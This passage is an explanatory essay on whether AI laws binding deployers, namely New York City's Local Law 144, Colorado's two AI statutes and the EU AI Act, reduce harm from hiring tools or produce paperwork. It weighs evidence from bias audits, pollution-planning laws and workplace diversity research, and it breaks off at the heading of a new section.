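# Do AI laws that bind deployers reduce harm or produce paperwork?

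## Deployers, developers and the three laws in question

Many organisations now use software that scores, ranks or sorts people when they decide whom to hire, lend to, insure or admit. To protect those people, legislatures can place duties on the developer that builds the software, the deployer that uses it, or both. New York City, Colorado and the European Union have all passed laws that bind deployers. Depending on the law, a deployer must commission an audit, assess risks, tell people that software will help decide their case, or keep a human in charge of the decision. Supporters expect these duties to prevent unfair and faulty decisions, while critics expect them to produce little besides paperwork. The dispute is partly about facts, and there is some evidence, though less than one might expect with three laws passed.

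Suppose an employer with an office in Manhattan receives 1,000 applications for several sales jobs. It licenses a résumé-ranking tool from a software firm in another state. The tool scores each résumé, and recruiters interview the people near the top of the list. The software firm chose the training data and knows how the tool calculates scores, but it may never learn who got a job. The employer sees the applicants and decides how far down the list to go, but it cannot look inside the model. If the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, each firm has only part of the information needed to notice.

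New York City's law makes employers responsible for ensuring that their automated employment decision tools are audited for bias. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, tells employers in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool". A vendor may commission an audit, but the employer is responsible if no audit is done.

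### Who counts as a deployer

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, like the employer above. A developer is an organisation that builds an AI system or puts it on the market. The EU's AI Act uses the term "provider" for a developer, and people in hiring usually say "vendor".

The legal definitions of a deployer cover more than large companies that buy expensive software. Article 3(4) of the AI Act, reproduced in AI Act Register Pilot's *Deployer obligations* (2026), covers any person or body using an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional activity. An organisation need not have paid for the tool. Under Colorado's new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a business is a deployer only if the tool's output is more than a minor factor in an important decision about someone and affects the outcome.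 Our employer would meet that test if its recruiters work down the ranked list, but probably not if they use the software only to schedule interviews.

One firm can be both deployer and developer. For example, a staffing agency might adapt a general scoring program to rank job candidates, use it to fill posts, and license it to clients. Under the Colorado statute, the agency is a deployer when it ranks its own candidates and a developer when it supplies the tool to others. A company that builds a ranking tool purely for internal use has only the deployer's duties, because the statute excludes such companies from its definition of "developer".

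In Europe a firm can also move from one role to the other, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps these shifts among the Act's six categories of actor. The simplest shift occurs under Article 25, as given in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, when a deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system and so takes on the provider's obligations. An employer that puts its own name on a licensed résumé tool could therefore take on many more duties.

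Most employers that use AI hiring tools lease them rather than build their own, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how 391 employers responded to New York's law. The researchers could not confirm any in-house systems in their sample.

### The three laws

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, forbids employers and employment agencies to use certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

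Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, from 2024, was the first comprehensive state AI statute in the United States. It would have required deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the legislature dropped all three requirements when it replaced the statute. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, shortly before the older law's start date of 30 June. The older law stays on the books until the new one takes effect, but a court order has kept the state from enforcing it. The new law centres on notices, explanations and a right to ask for human review, and is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

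Enforcement may not begin on that date. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block Colorado's rules, and the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the state's attorney general from enforcing either law for now. The order covers any violation up to 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI has not yet filed. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the state's rules to file it. If the order stands, a deployer that ignored the new law in early January would face no state penalty, then or later. The attorney general's office has also said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that such a statement does not bind future enforcement.

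The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Deployers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, must among other things follow the provider's instructions and assign people to oversee the system, and some must assess its impact on fundamental rights. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but European legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and unready national authorities. Systems already on the market by then will fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged résumé tool from 2027 without ever having to comply. Deployers already have one lighter duty, to support staff in learning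 about AI.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main deployer duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates | In operation; the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023 |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Reasonable care, risk-management programme, impact assessments, notices | Never enforced; the repeal, signed on 14 May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
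| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools that materially influence important decisions | Notice before use, explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, data correction, human review on request | Due to apply from 1 January 2027; a court order holds back enforcement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers, among others | Use according to instructions, human oversight, monitoring; impact assessment for some | Due to apply from 2 December 2027 for hiring and other listed uses |

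### Process duties and outcome liability

A process duty requires a party to carry out and document certain steps, whatever the result. Outcome liability makes a party legally responsible for harm it caused, regardless of the steps it took beforehand. Much of the argument over deployer laws depends on how the two relate.

Local Law 144 imposes almost only procedural duties. Suppose the Manhattan employer had 600 male and 400 female applicants and interviewed 150 of the men and 60 of the women. The men's selection rate is 25% and the women's is 15%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.6, well under 0.8, the usual warning sign in American employment practice. The employer satisfies the law by having an independent auditor calculate that ratio, publishing it and sending the notices. It does not have to change the tool or stop using it, as the department explicitly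 tells employers.

Under discrimination law, by contrast, a woman who believes that the tool cost her an interview can take her claim to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which considers whether unlawful discrimination occurred. An employer can publish a clean audit and still lose an age discrimination case, because the audit does not cover age. An employer that skips the audit breaks Local Law 144 even if it discriminates against nobody.

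*Null Compliance* points out that an employer that publishes a poor audit result may expose itself to other kinds of liability, which gives some firms a reason to avoid producing the information the law requires.

Colorado's new law combines process duties with liability for harm. The process duties are notices and three years of record-keeping. For harm, the law relies on the state's existing anti-discrimination law and has courts divide fault between developer and deployer according to their relative responsibility. A contract clause that would make the other party pay for a firm's own discrimination is generally void, and compliance with the notice and record-keeping rules is no defence. The duty of reasonable care in Colorado's earlier AI law fell somewhere between the two types, since it set a standard for the deployer's conduct without guaranteeing any result.

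### Paper compliance, reduced harm and the steps between

Paper compliance means completing the documented steps a law requires without reducing the risk the law targets. It need not involve bad faith. An employer can hire a careful auditor, publish the results on time and still leave every applicant's chances unchanged.

These laws reduce harm if fewer people suffer an unfair or faulty decision than would have without the duty. Testing this requires a comparison, for example of the same employers before and after the law, or of employers inside the city with similar ones outside it. For the résumé tool, the relevant outcomes are how often qualified applicants miss an interview and whether that happens more to some groups than to others. If audits appear and those figures stay flat, the law has produced paper compliance. The number of audits doesn't show whether harm fell. An employer might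 drop the tool to avoid the audit, for instance, and go back to recruiters, who could be fairer or less fair than the software and whose decisions don't require a published audit.

For a duty on deployers to reduce harm by the ordinary route, five things have to happen. The résumé tool shows what each involves.

1. The deployer sees that the law applies. Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Two employers with identical tools can therefore reach different answers, if one gives the score more weight than anything else and the other treats it as a minor factor.

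2. The deployer does the required work. The employer hires an independent auditor and hands over past scores along with applicants' sex and race. If it never collected those details it cannot guess them, because the city forbids inferred data, and it may have to fall back on test data.

3. The work measures the real risk. The audit above finds the gap between men and women. It would miss a tool that marks down applicants over 50, since it compares only groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity. It could also miss the gap between men and women if the auditor pooled this employer's applicants with those of many other firms.

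4. The finding changes the system or its use. The employer might interview further down the list, stop using the score for sales jobs, or press the vendor to retrain the model. Some of these remedies are in its own hands. The EU's 2026 amendments recognise that bias can come from what deployers do as well as from what providers build. Retraining is a matter for the vendor.

5. The change reduces harm. Suppose the employer invites 40 more women, which brings their selection rate up to 25% and the impact ratio to 1. If the interviewers judge fairly, some qualified women now get jobs that they would have lost. If the interviewers share the tool's bias, next year's audit looks better and the hiring stays the same.

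A failure at any step stops the process, so moderate losses add up quickly. In a hypothetical case where each of the five steps succeeds four times out of five and the failures are unrelated, only about a third of cases reach the end (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A single weak step can also limit the whole process. If only one covered employer in twenty recognised that the law applied to it, perfect audits and prompt repairs by that employer would not help applicants to the other nineteen.

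These laws could also reduce harm in other ways. According to *Null Compliance*, Local Law 144 rests partly on the idea that published audits let job seekers choose where to apply, which gives employers and vendors a reason to prefer fairer models. A vendor that expects an audit could retrain its model and fix a fault before anyone measures it. Colorado's new law applies to individual decisions. A rejected applicant receives an explanation and can ask for a review, which is provided "to the extent commercially reasonable" by a trained person who can overturn the result and must not simply defer to the software. This might help the applicant who asks, but the ranking tool stays the same for everyone else unless the employer learns from the reversals.

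### How far the evidence reaches

Only New York's law has a record of its main deployer duties in practice, and that record concerns bias by sex, race and ethnicity in hiring and promotion. Five months after enforcement began, *Null Compliance* concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing discrimination. Colorado's older statute has no enforcement record, leaving only its text and the political argument over it to study. The state's newer statute has so far led to draft rules and a lawsuit. For the EU's high-risk duties, the best available guide is experience with similar obligations under other laws.

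This also limits "safety" here mostly to protection from unfair or faulty decisions about a particular person, such as a rejected job application or a refused loan. Injuries from AI-controlled machinery and the misuse of very capable models raise different problems. If New York's audits turned out to do little for job applicants, a regulator could learn something about audits that don't require anyone to act on the results, but much less about whether a hospital should have to test a diagnostic system before using it on patients.

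## The case for placing duties on deployers

Supporters of deployer duties can accept that developers are also responsible for harm, but they argue that deployers control some of the factors that determine whether a tool does harm, and that a law binding only developers will miss those factors. They add that a local government can reach deployers more easily than developers, and that deployers will pass the pressure on to the companies that sell them tools. Each claim implies effects that researchers could look for.

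### How use changes the harm

The Manhattan employer described earlier interviewed 150 of 600 men and 60 of 400 women, for an impact ratio of 0.6. Suppose that those were the applicants who scored 80 or more, and that 300 men and 180 women scored at least 60. If recruiters had interviewed everyone who scored at least 60, the selection rates would have been 50% and 45% and the ratio 0.9. With the same software and applicants, only the higher cut-off produces a ratio below 0.8, the warning line known as the four-fifths rule.

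The numbers would also change with a different pool of applicants, or if recruiters read every résumé and used the score only to settle close calls. The developer could test a range of cut-offs before selling the tool, but it would not know which one a customer will choose or who will apply.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to. The model never receives that part, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email scanners.

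Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives only partial support to deployer duties in hiring. It mainly concerns misuse, and they say their argument extends to problems such as bias "though less strongly". An employer doesn't usually hide its purpose from the software, and a developer can check on test data whether its tool scores women lower than men. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, O'Keefe (2024) objects to blanket statements in either direction, arguing that some safety measures work best at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar position. They accept that work on models is useful, and they think developers should, morally speaking, bear some of the costs of harmful uses. The argument from use therefore supports binding deployers as well as developers, but it is a poor reason to bind deployers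 alone.

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. Recital 93, in the preamble, justifies the deployers' share on the ground that they are best placed to know the setting and the people affected, and so can notice risks that the provider did not foresee.

If use matters this much, audits of one product at several employers should show clearly different impact ratios, and an employer should be able to change its own ratio by adjusting the cut-off or its instructions to recruiters. If the gap were much the same everywhere, that would suggest a fault in the model, which the developer could find with a single test at lower cost.

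### Contact with the person affected

A rejected applicant usually knows the employer's name and may never learn the vendor's. Only the employer can tell the applicant beforehand that software will help decide. It is also the one that can correct a record, for example when the software has missed five years of work experience on a résumé, and have a person look again. Colorado's new statute gives deployers duties of this kind.

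The case for requiring deployers to give notice is hard to dispute, but the case for requiring them to explain decisions is less convincing. An employer can tell an applicant that a low score counted against her, but perhaps only the vendor can say why the score was low. A duty to explain works well only if the vendor supplies the reasons.

Some applicants who receive a notice will probably ask for corrections or a human review, and reviewers will probably reverse some of the decisions. A low number of requests would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the tool makes few mistakes or that nobody reads the notices. The share of reviews that end in a reversal would be more informative, though it would also be low if reviewers trusted the software too readily.

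### Pressure on sellers

An employer that must have its tool audited has a reason to ask for evidence before it buys. Suppose a vendor has 300 customers, 30 of which hire in New York City. If those 30 threaten to leave unless the vendor closes a gap in the tool's results for men and women, and the vendor corrects the one model that all its customers share, applicants to the other 270 employers also benefit, even though the city has no authority over those employers. The buyer-pressure argument is attractive to local lawmakers because a small jurisdiction could improve a product sold across the country.

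The closest evidence comes from environmental management. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, a synthesis of a Harvard conference in the mid-2000s, Coglianese and Nash describe how US carmakers required their suppliers to adopt environmental management systems, which are formal procedures for setting goals and checking progress. They also report a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities by Richard Andrews and colleagues, which compared facilities that had adopted such a system because a customer demanded it with facilities that had no system and faced no such demand. Managers at the facilities that had adopted a system reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks. The two groups did not differ significantly on other measures, including air and water emissions.

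So buyers can change how sellers operate, at least somewhat. But the managers were rating their own facilities, and a carmaker has far more influence over a parts supplier than a shop hiring six salespeople has over a national software firm. If the argument holds for AI hiring, contracts will start to require test results and vendors will change their models in response. A vendor that only commissions a report for its customers to publish gives them evidence but does not improve its models.

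If the argument is correct, New York's law is also harder to evaluate. A vendor that fixes its model for everyone improves hiring inside and outside the city, so comparing the city with other places would show little difference even if the law had worked. Researchers would have to follow the product over time instead.

### Local reach

A city can send an inspector to an employer with a local office. The firm that built the software may have no office or staff there, and if it sells through another company, the city may not know whom to contact. For a city council that wants to act before the national legislature does, local users may be the only practical target. States have more options, and Colorado's legislature bound developers as well as deployers in both of its statutes.

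The drawback of placing duties on deployers is that a popular tool has perhaps thousands of them but only one developer. The city has legal authority over each deployer, but it needs staff to use it. US food regulation shows how limited inspections can be. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors about once a year, and in around half of the visits the product line that inspectors had picked was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) cite these figures in *Management-Based Regulation* when they ask whether regulators can check the plans they require.

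If local reach is an advantage, enforcement records should show a regulator finding local deployers that skipped their duties and making them comply. The number of inspections and penalties matters, as does how the regulator chose whom to inspect. A regulator that only waits for complaints gains little from being nearby, because applicants who never learn that software scored them won't know to complain.

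### Why regulators require planning

Many deployer duties require a firm to examine its own risks but don't specify what it must do about them. Coglianese and Lazer call this approach management-based regulation. Under it, a firm must analyse its operations, plan improvements and usually keep records of what it does. A regulator could instead prescribe a technology, for example by making every employer use an approved scoring method, or set a required result, such as a minimum impact ratio.

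Coglianese and Lazer argue that whether this makes sense depends on how similar the regulated firms are and how cheaply the regulator can measure the result it wants. Prescribing a technology works well when firms are similar, and requiring a result works well when it is cheap to measure. When firms vary widely and results are hard to measure, both approaches work badly, and the regulator has to rely on what firms know about their own operations. Harvard researchers working on a related model add that planning duties are more likely to be the cheaper option when the size of the risk is uncertain, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (2004), a progress report to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

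Deployers of AI meet these conditions fairly well. A hospital, a lender and a retailer use different systems on different people, and it is hard to detect when a qualified applicant was never interviewed. Selection rates by sex and race meet the conditions less well, because once an auditor has calculated an impact ratio, a regulator could in principle set a minimum for it, though such a rule could face legal objections.

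Requiring a plan does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's choice in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost *C*, or skip planning and face an expected penalty *P₁*. Once it has a plan, it can carry the plan out and receive a payoff *M*, which may be negative, or do nothing and face an expected penalty *P₂*. It will carry out the plan whenever *M* is greater than −*P₂*.

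The bias audit is the planning stage here. Suppose it costs our employer $20,000 and the employer expects only $5,000 of benefit from acting on the findings. It will then commission an audit only if the expected penalty for skipping one exceeds $15,000. Suppose the audit shows that a lower cut-off would be fairer. If lowering it would leave the employer $8,000 better off, perhaps by bringing in better salespeople, the employer will do so voluntarily. If the change would instead leave it $8,000 worse off, it will act only if the expected penalty for doing nothing exceeds $8,000. Local Law 144 penalizes employers for skipping the audit but not for ignoring its results, so it relies on employers finding profitable changes.

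Coglianese and Lazer suspect that the most common case is that firms lack sufficient reason either to plan or to act, so the law must require both and the regulator must be able to check both. But penalties for inaction can make firms less willing to plan. In one of their examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million, which makes planning worth $100,000 before its cost. If there is also a 10% chance that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on something the plan reveals, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not plan.

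By their account, New York's law is also a weak form of the approach. They consider it only an elementary form of management-based regulation to make firms collect and disclose information in the hope that managers will pay attention. The risk-management programmes in Colorado's repealed statute came closer to the full version.

### Evidence from food safety and pollution

The United States has applied management-based rules to meat and poultry plants since the late 1990s, requiring them to identify the points where contamination can occur, set limits for each, monitor them and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer report that *Salmonella* in inspected meat then fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. The fall can't be credited to planning alone, because the figures compare the periods before and after the rules with no control group, and the Department of Agriculture was also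 setting and testing limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. The department also found significant violations of the planning rules in 44 of the 47 plants it reviewed in depth in 2000–01.

A Massachusetts pollution law gives a better test. It requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study how they use them and write a plan to use less. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firm need not follow it and the public cannot see it. Even so, about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Nash suggest that firms may not look for changes that save money and cut pollution until someone makes them, because the search itself is costly.

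Massachusetts also reported large falls in toxic emissions, but so did many other New England states without comparable laws. Separating the effect of planning laws from the general trend requires comparing plants under such laws with plants elsewhere. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, made this comparison for 14 states that adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, using data on just over 31,000 US manufacturing plants over time. Bennear examined whether plants under the rules changed their total releases more, did more to prevent pollution, or reported fewer chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of such releases.

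Plants under the rules cut their total releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, describing an earlier chapter by Bennear, put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants not under the rules. That is a large effect if it is an average per plant, since the 6,486 plants in a separate panel that reported every year from 1988 to 2003 released about 197,000 pounds each per year.

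This is the best evidence that a duty to plan can reduce harm even when the law does not dictate the result, but the data have a weakness. Plants report a chemical only when they use more than a threshold amount, so a plant that drops just below it disappears from the record while still polluting. Researchers on the same Harvard project estimated, according to the EPA report, that up to 40% of the observed decline in Massachusetts might reflect plants no longer having to report. Bennear's check on the number of chemicals reported addresses part of the problem, but the Massachusetts estimate is still a reason to be more cautious about the size of the effect than about its direction.

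A later study, Bui and Kapon's *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (2011), also found a benefit. Across a panel of 6,486 plants, state pollution-prevention programmes reduced average releases by 11% to 15%. These programmes offered technical advice, grants and awards, and some imposed filing fees or penalties for not reporting. The study did not isolate the effect of planning requirements. It found no significant direct effect in states that adopted their programmes late, where plants seem to have learned from programmes elsewhere through their industries. Fees and penalties changed releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

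If the same holds for AI, deployer duties should have more effect on what an outsider can check, such as selection rates by sex, than on what an outsider cannot see, such as how far a recruiter defers to a score. Advice from the regulator might also matter as much as the threat of a fine.

It is uncertain how far the pollution results apply to software. A factory manager who finds waste in a production line can usually change the line, but an employer that finds bias in a leased tool can change only how it uses the tool, unless the vendor cooperates. Bennear also had a national register that covered plants with and without planning duties. Employers outside New York City generally publish no comparable record of how their software ranks applicants, so researchers would have to collect that data before doing a similar study of Local Law 144.

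## The case that these duties yield paperwork

Sceptics of deployer duties have their own precedent in US employment discrimination law. Virtually every US company has adopted anti-discrimination policies since the Civil Rights Act of 1964, yet women and minorities remain under-represented in high-level jobs and tend to earn less. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that the policies achieved so little because the organisations a law regulates gradually come to decide what it means, a process known as legal endogeneity.

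### How a vague duty becomes a file

Because the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination in general terms, employers have to work out how to comply. Their lawyers and personnel specialists recommend measures that outsiders can see, such as a written policy, a training course or a grievance procedure. These show good intentions while leaving managers free to hire and promote much as before.

Frank Dobbin points out in his review of *Working Law* that judges define compliance only in reaction to the defences that employers' lawyers present. A judge who has heard many employers cite a grievance procedure may come to see having one as what a responsible employer does. According to another review of the book, courts eventually equate the internal programme with obeying the law. The US Supreme Court moved some way in this direction in 1998, when it ruled that an employer can sometimes escape liability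 for a supervisor's harassment if it took reasonable care to prevent the harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to complain internally.

Deployer duties could have the same result. Suppose a statute requires the Manhattan employer to take "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination. Its lawyers buy a risk-management template, a manager fills it in, and an officer signs it every year, while recruiters keep interviewing from the top of the list. When a rejected applicant sues, the employer produces five signed templates, and a judge with no other idea of what reasonable care looks like may accept them. Colorado's repealed statute would have made this easier, because it would have given deployers that met its requirements a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

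The accounting scholar Michael Power described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors cannot examine everything an organisation does, so they often check whether it has a system for checking itself. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit, but an outsider may learn little from them about the underlying work.

Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, applied Edelman's theory to privacy after interviewing engineers, privacy professionals and vendor executives. Waldman concluded that "mere symbols of compliance are standing in for real privacy protections", and counted training, audits and paper trails among the symbols. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but there is some direct evidence that firms' documents differ from their conduct. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* examined more than 2,500 apps in the Spanish Google Play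 store after the EU's top court in 2020 struck down the main legal arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The firms' privacy policies did not match where their apps sent data. Studies that rely on firms' own accounts may therefore overstate compliance.

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec, commenting on Edelman's book, identifies three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries. AI laws meet them to different degrees. The EU's duty to assign people to oversee a system meets all three, partly because there is no agreed way to measure whether an overseer improves decisions. Local Law 144 at least requires a number. Its ambiguity is mostly about which employers it covers, so the theory predicts that employers will avoid the law more often than they will fill in empty forms.

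### Audit washing

An organisation engages in audit washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", when it uses a weak audit to make a system look acceptable. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, warns that such an organisation "can claim credit without doing the work". Goodman and Tréhu think a bad audit can be worse than none, because it gives false assurance and may excuse the harm it was supposed to prevent.

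Outsiders struggle to tell good audits from bad ones. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that carry out algorithmic audits or do directly relevant work. It found that audits are so poorly defined that a claim to have passed one is hard to verify. In hiring, for example, an employer could publish an accurate audit of sex and race and let applicants infer that the tool is also fair to older people, though the audit did not consider age.

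### The incentive not to know

Some employers will prefer no audit to audit washing, because a poor published result can help rejected applicants sue. An employer that never calculates the ratio may also be able to say truthfully that it did not know what it was.

Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and publishing a ratio below 0.8 would add $200,000 to an employer's expected legal costs. Auditing then has an expected cost of $30,000 for an employer that sees a 5% chance of such a result, and $120,000 for one that sees a 50% chance. If both expect to pay $50,000 in penalties for skipping the audit, the first will commission it and the second will not. The employers most likely to have a biased tool are therefore the least likely to test it, and the published audits will show less bias than there is across the tools in use. Local Law 144 caps the penalty at $1,500 per instance, so matching the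 second employer's expected cost would take 80 maximum fines.

Employers seem to make similar choices about another record, the EEO-1. Medium and large private employers in the United States must file this form each year, counting their workers by job category, race and sex, but they need not publish it. Thomas Bourveau, Rachel Flam and Anthony Le studied some 800 large federal contractors using forms that became public through litigation. Withholding the form was associated with the racial gap in a contractor's management. This fits the incentive not to publish, although other differences between the firms could also explain it.

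### Which equality measures changed who became a manager

The EEO-1 forms also provide the best test of whether workplace equality programmes work. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combines the forms of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a telephone survey that asked personnel managers when their workplaces had adopted any of seven diversity measures. The paper compares the make-up of management at each workplace before and after it adopted a measure, allowing for changes that affected all workplaces in the same year.

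This method accounts for stable differences between firms, but not for changes such as the arrival of a new chief executive who both sets up a committee and promotes more women. The researchers looked for signs of such changes two and three years before each adoption, and controlling for them barely altered the results.

The table gives the estimated change in the odds that a manager belongs to each group. "None" means no statistically significant change.

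| Measure or event | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | none | +4% |
| Mentoring programme | none | +24% | none |
| Networking programme | +8% | none | −9% |
| Diversity training for managers | none | −7% | none |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | none | −8% |
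| Discrimination lawsuit | +15% | +4% | +3% |
| Federal compliance review | +8% | none | +8% |

The most consistent gains followed measures that made particular people responsible for results. Diversity training, which 39% of the workplaces offered by 2002, did little, though it worked better for white women where someone was responsible for diversity. Only 19% had a diversity committee and 11% had full-time diversity staff. Even the best measures had small absolute effects. A committee raised black women's share of management from about 1.4% to 1.8% in the average workplace that set one up.

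Sceptics can cite the results for training as support, but the results for affirmative action plans count against them. Federal contractors had to write a plan each year that analysed their workforce, set goals and put an official in charge. Employers could easily have filed these plans and forgotten them, yet modest gains for white women and black men followed. An earlier study by Jonathan Leonard, which Kalev and colleagues cite, found that contractors' hiring goals helped although virtually no employer met them.

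Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev (2015), in *Rage against the Iron Cage*, used the same survey, with 816 workplaces, to study more bureaucratic measures. One was a compulsory test for people seeking management jobs, the nearest equivalent to a résumé score because both are meant to limit a manager's discretion. In workplaces with neither a federal contract nor a diversity manager, adopting a test reduced white women's share of management by 10%, black women's by 14% and Hispanic women's by 17%. The researchers attribute this to resentment, citing older studies in which managers tested only some candidates or ignored the scores. They could not observe the managers' motives directly.

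Grievance procedures also did badly, reducing black men's share of management by 8% and black women's by 5% when there was no outside monitoring. This is probably the best evidence for Edelman's theory, since courts have given employers credit for procedures that were followed by these declines.

Among federal contractors, whose employment practices the Labor Department can review, the losses associated with job tests disappeared. The prospect of a review seems to have mattered, because completed reviews did not improve the tests' effects. But on most measures monitoring only removed the damage, so an employer that paid for a test and for the staff to satisfy the monitors would often have seen no net gain.

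Two later analyses largely agree. Dobbin and Kalev (2022), in *Getting to Diversity*, extended the workforce data to 2015 and found that most effects held. Grievance procedures for civil-rights complaints still had negative effects for six of the seven under-represented groups, and a written diversity policy brought almost no gains. The extended data omit programmes adopted after 2002, so a workplace that formed its first committee in 2008 counts as having none.

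Sitzmann, Schwartz and Stansifer (2024), in *The Most Common DEI Practices Actually Undermine Diversity*, compared the effectiveness of 16 practices from the same data with how often employers used them. The more common practices tended to be less effective, with a correlation of −0.48. With only 16 practices, that correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

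All four analyses depend on the same survey of employers, so they don't independently confirm one another. They also measure who became a manager, which is only an indirect sign of discrimination. Still, they are relevant to whether a finding under a deployer law leads to a changed decision. Assigning an overseer who answers for the results may help, but training recruiters about bias and recording who attended probably won't.

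### Sceptics who want more and sceptics who want less

Critics who agree that deployers produce paperwork disagree about the remedy. Researchers and civil-rights advocates mostly want stronger duties. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 post on ICLR Blogposts, says fairness audits work as "legitimation theater rather than mechanisms of genuine accountability" and calls for more substantive accountability, with a say for affected communities. Edelman and Waldman broadly share this view, since both want the law to achieve what it promised.

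Business groups want fewer duties and object mainly to the cost. They also object to legal uncertainty. The US Chamber of Commerce, for example, has complained that Colorado's enforcement priorities are not binding. Business groups had also campaigned against the state's original statute.

The monitoring results are more useful for resolving this disagreement than the evidence on paperwork. If regulators will never check compliance, the case for repeal is fairly strong, because deployers will pay for documents that change little and may do harm. If regulators can check, the evidence from federal contractors gives some reason to keep the duties and fund inspectors. The likely gains are modest, though, and a legislature would have to weigh them against the cost to every deployer.

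### What would make the records useful

Supporters reply that a document can matter years after someone files it. Goodman and Trehu (2023) note in *Algorithmic Auditing* that audits may become a basis for enforcing consumer-protection law even where no statute requires them. A published ratio of 0.6 changes nothing for this year's applicants, but it gives the city's Commission on Human Rights a starting point for an investigation.

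The more useful a record is to a plaintiff, the more reason a deployer has to avoid creating it. Legislators could offer deployers immunity in exchange for an audit, an arrangement Goodman and Trehu also mention. Deployers would no longer fear what an audit might reveal, but the audit would become the kind of shield Edelman warns about. Raising the penalty for skipping the audit would push deployers to do it without granting them immunity, provided the regulator can find those that skip it.

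The EEO-1 form is itself paperwork, and filing it probably had little immediate effect on most employers. Yet without it, nobody could have shown that diversity training was failing. Employers report the same categories every year, even when the results make them look bad, and a government agency keeps the forms. The form also records who holds the jobs, which a firm's account of its own procedures would not show. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is considering ending the collection, according to *Workplace Diversity and Financial Performance* by the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow.

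An audit must also be able to find problems. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least "black-box" access, which lets them choose a system's inputs and see its outputs. An auditor could then submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box tests miss some problems. In hiring, the tests would also miss how recruiters use the scores, so a deployer should record the cut-offs recruiters used and how often they overrode the ranking.

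Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, in which the legal presumption decides who loses when evidence is thin. If the Manhattan employer's tool and recruiters treated both sexes alike, a gap as large as its 25% of 600 men against 15% of 400 women would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. A smaller employer that interviewed 15 of 60 men and 6 of 40 women has the same impact ratio, 0.6, but its gap would arise by chance more than one time in five. If the law presumes that a tool is fair until the figures prove otherwise, the smaller employer passes. If it must instead show that its ratio is at least 0.8, it fails or must gather more data. Two regulators could read the same audit and reach opposite conclusions, so a statute that requires the audit without assigning the burden of proof lets deployers choose the reading that suits them.

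## The case for binding developers, or for relying on liability

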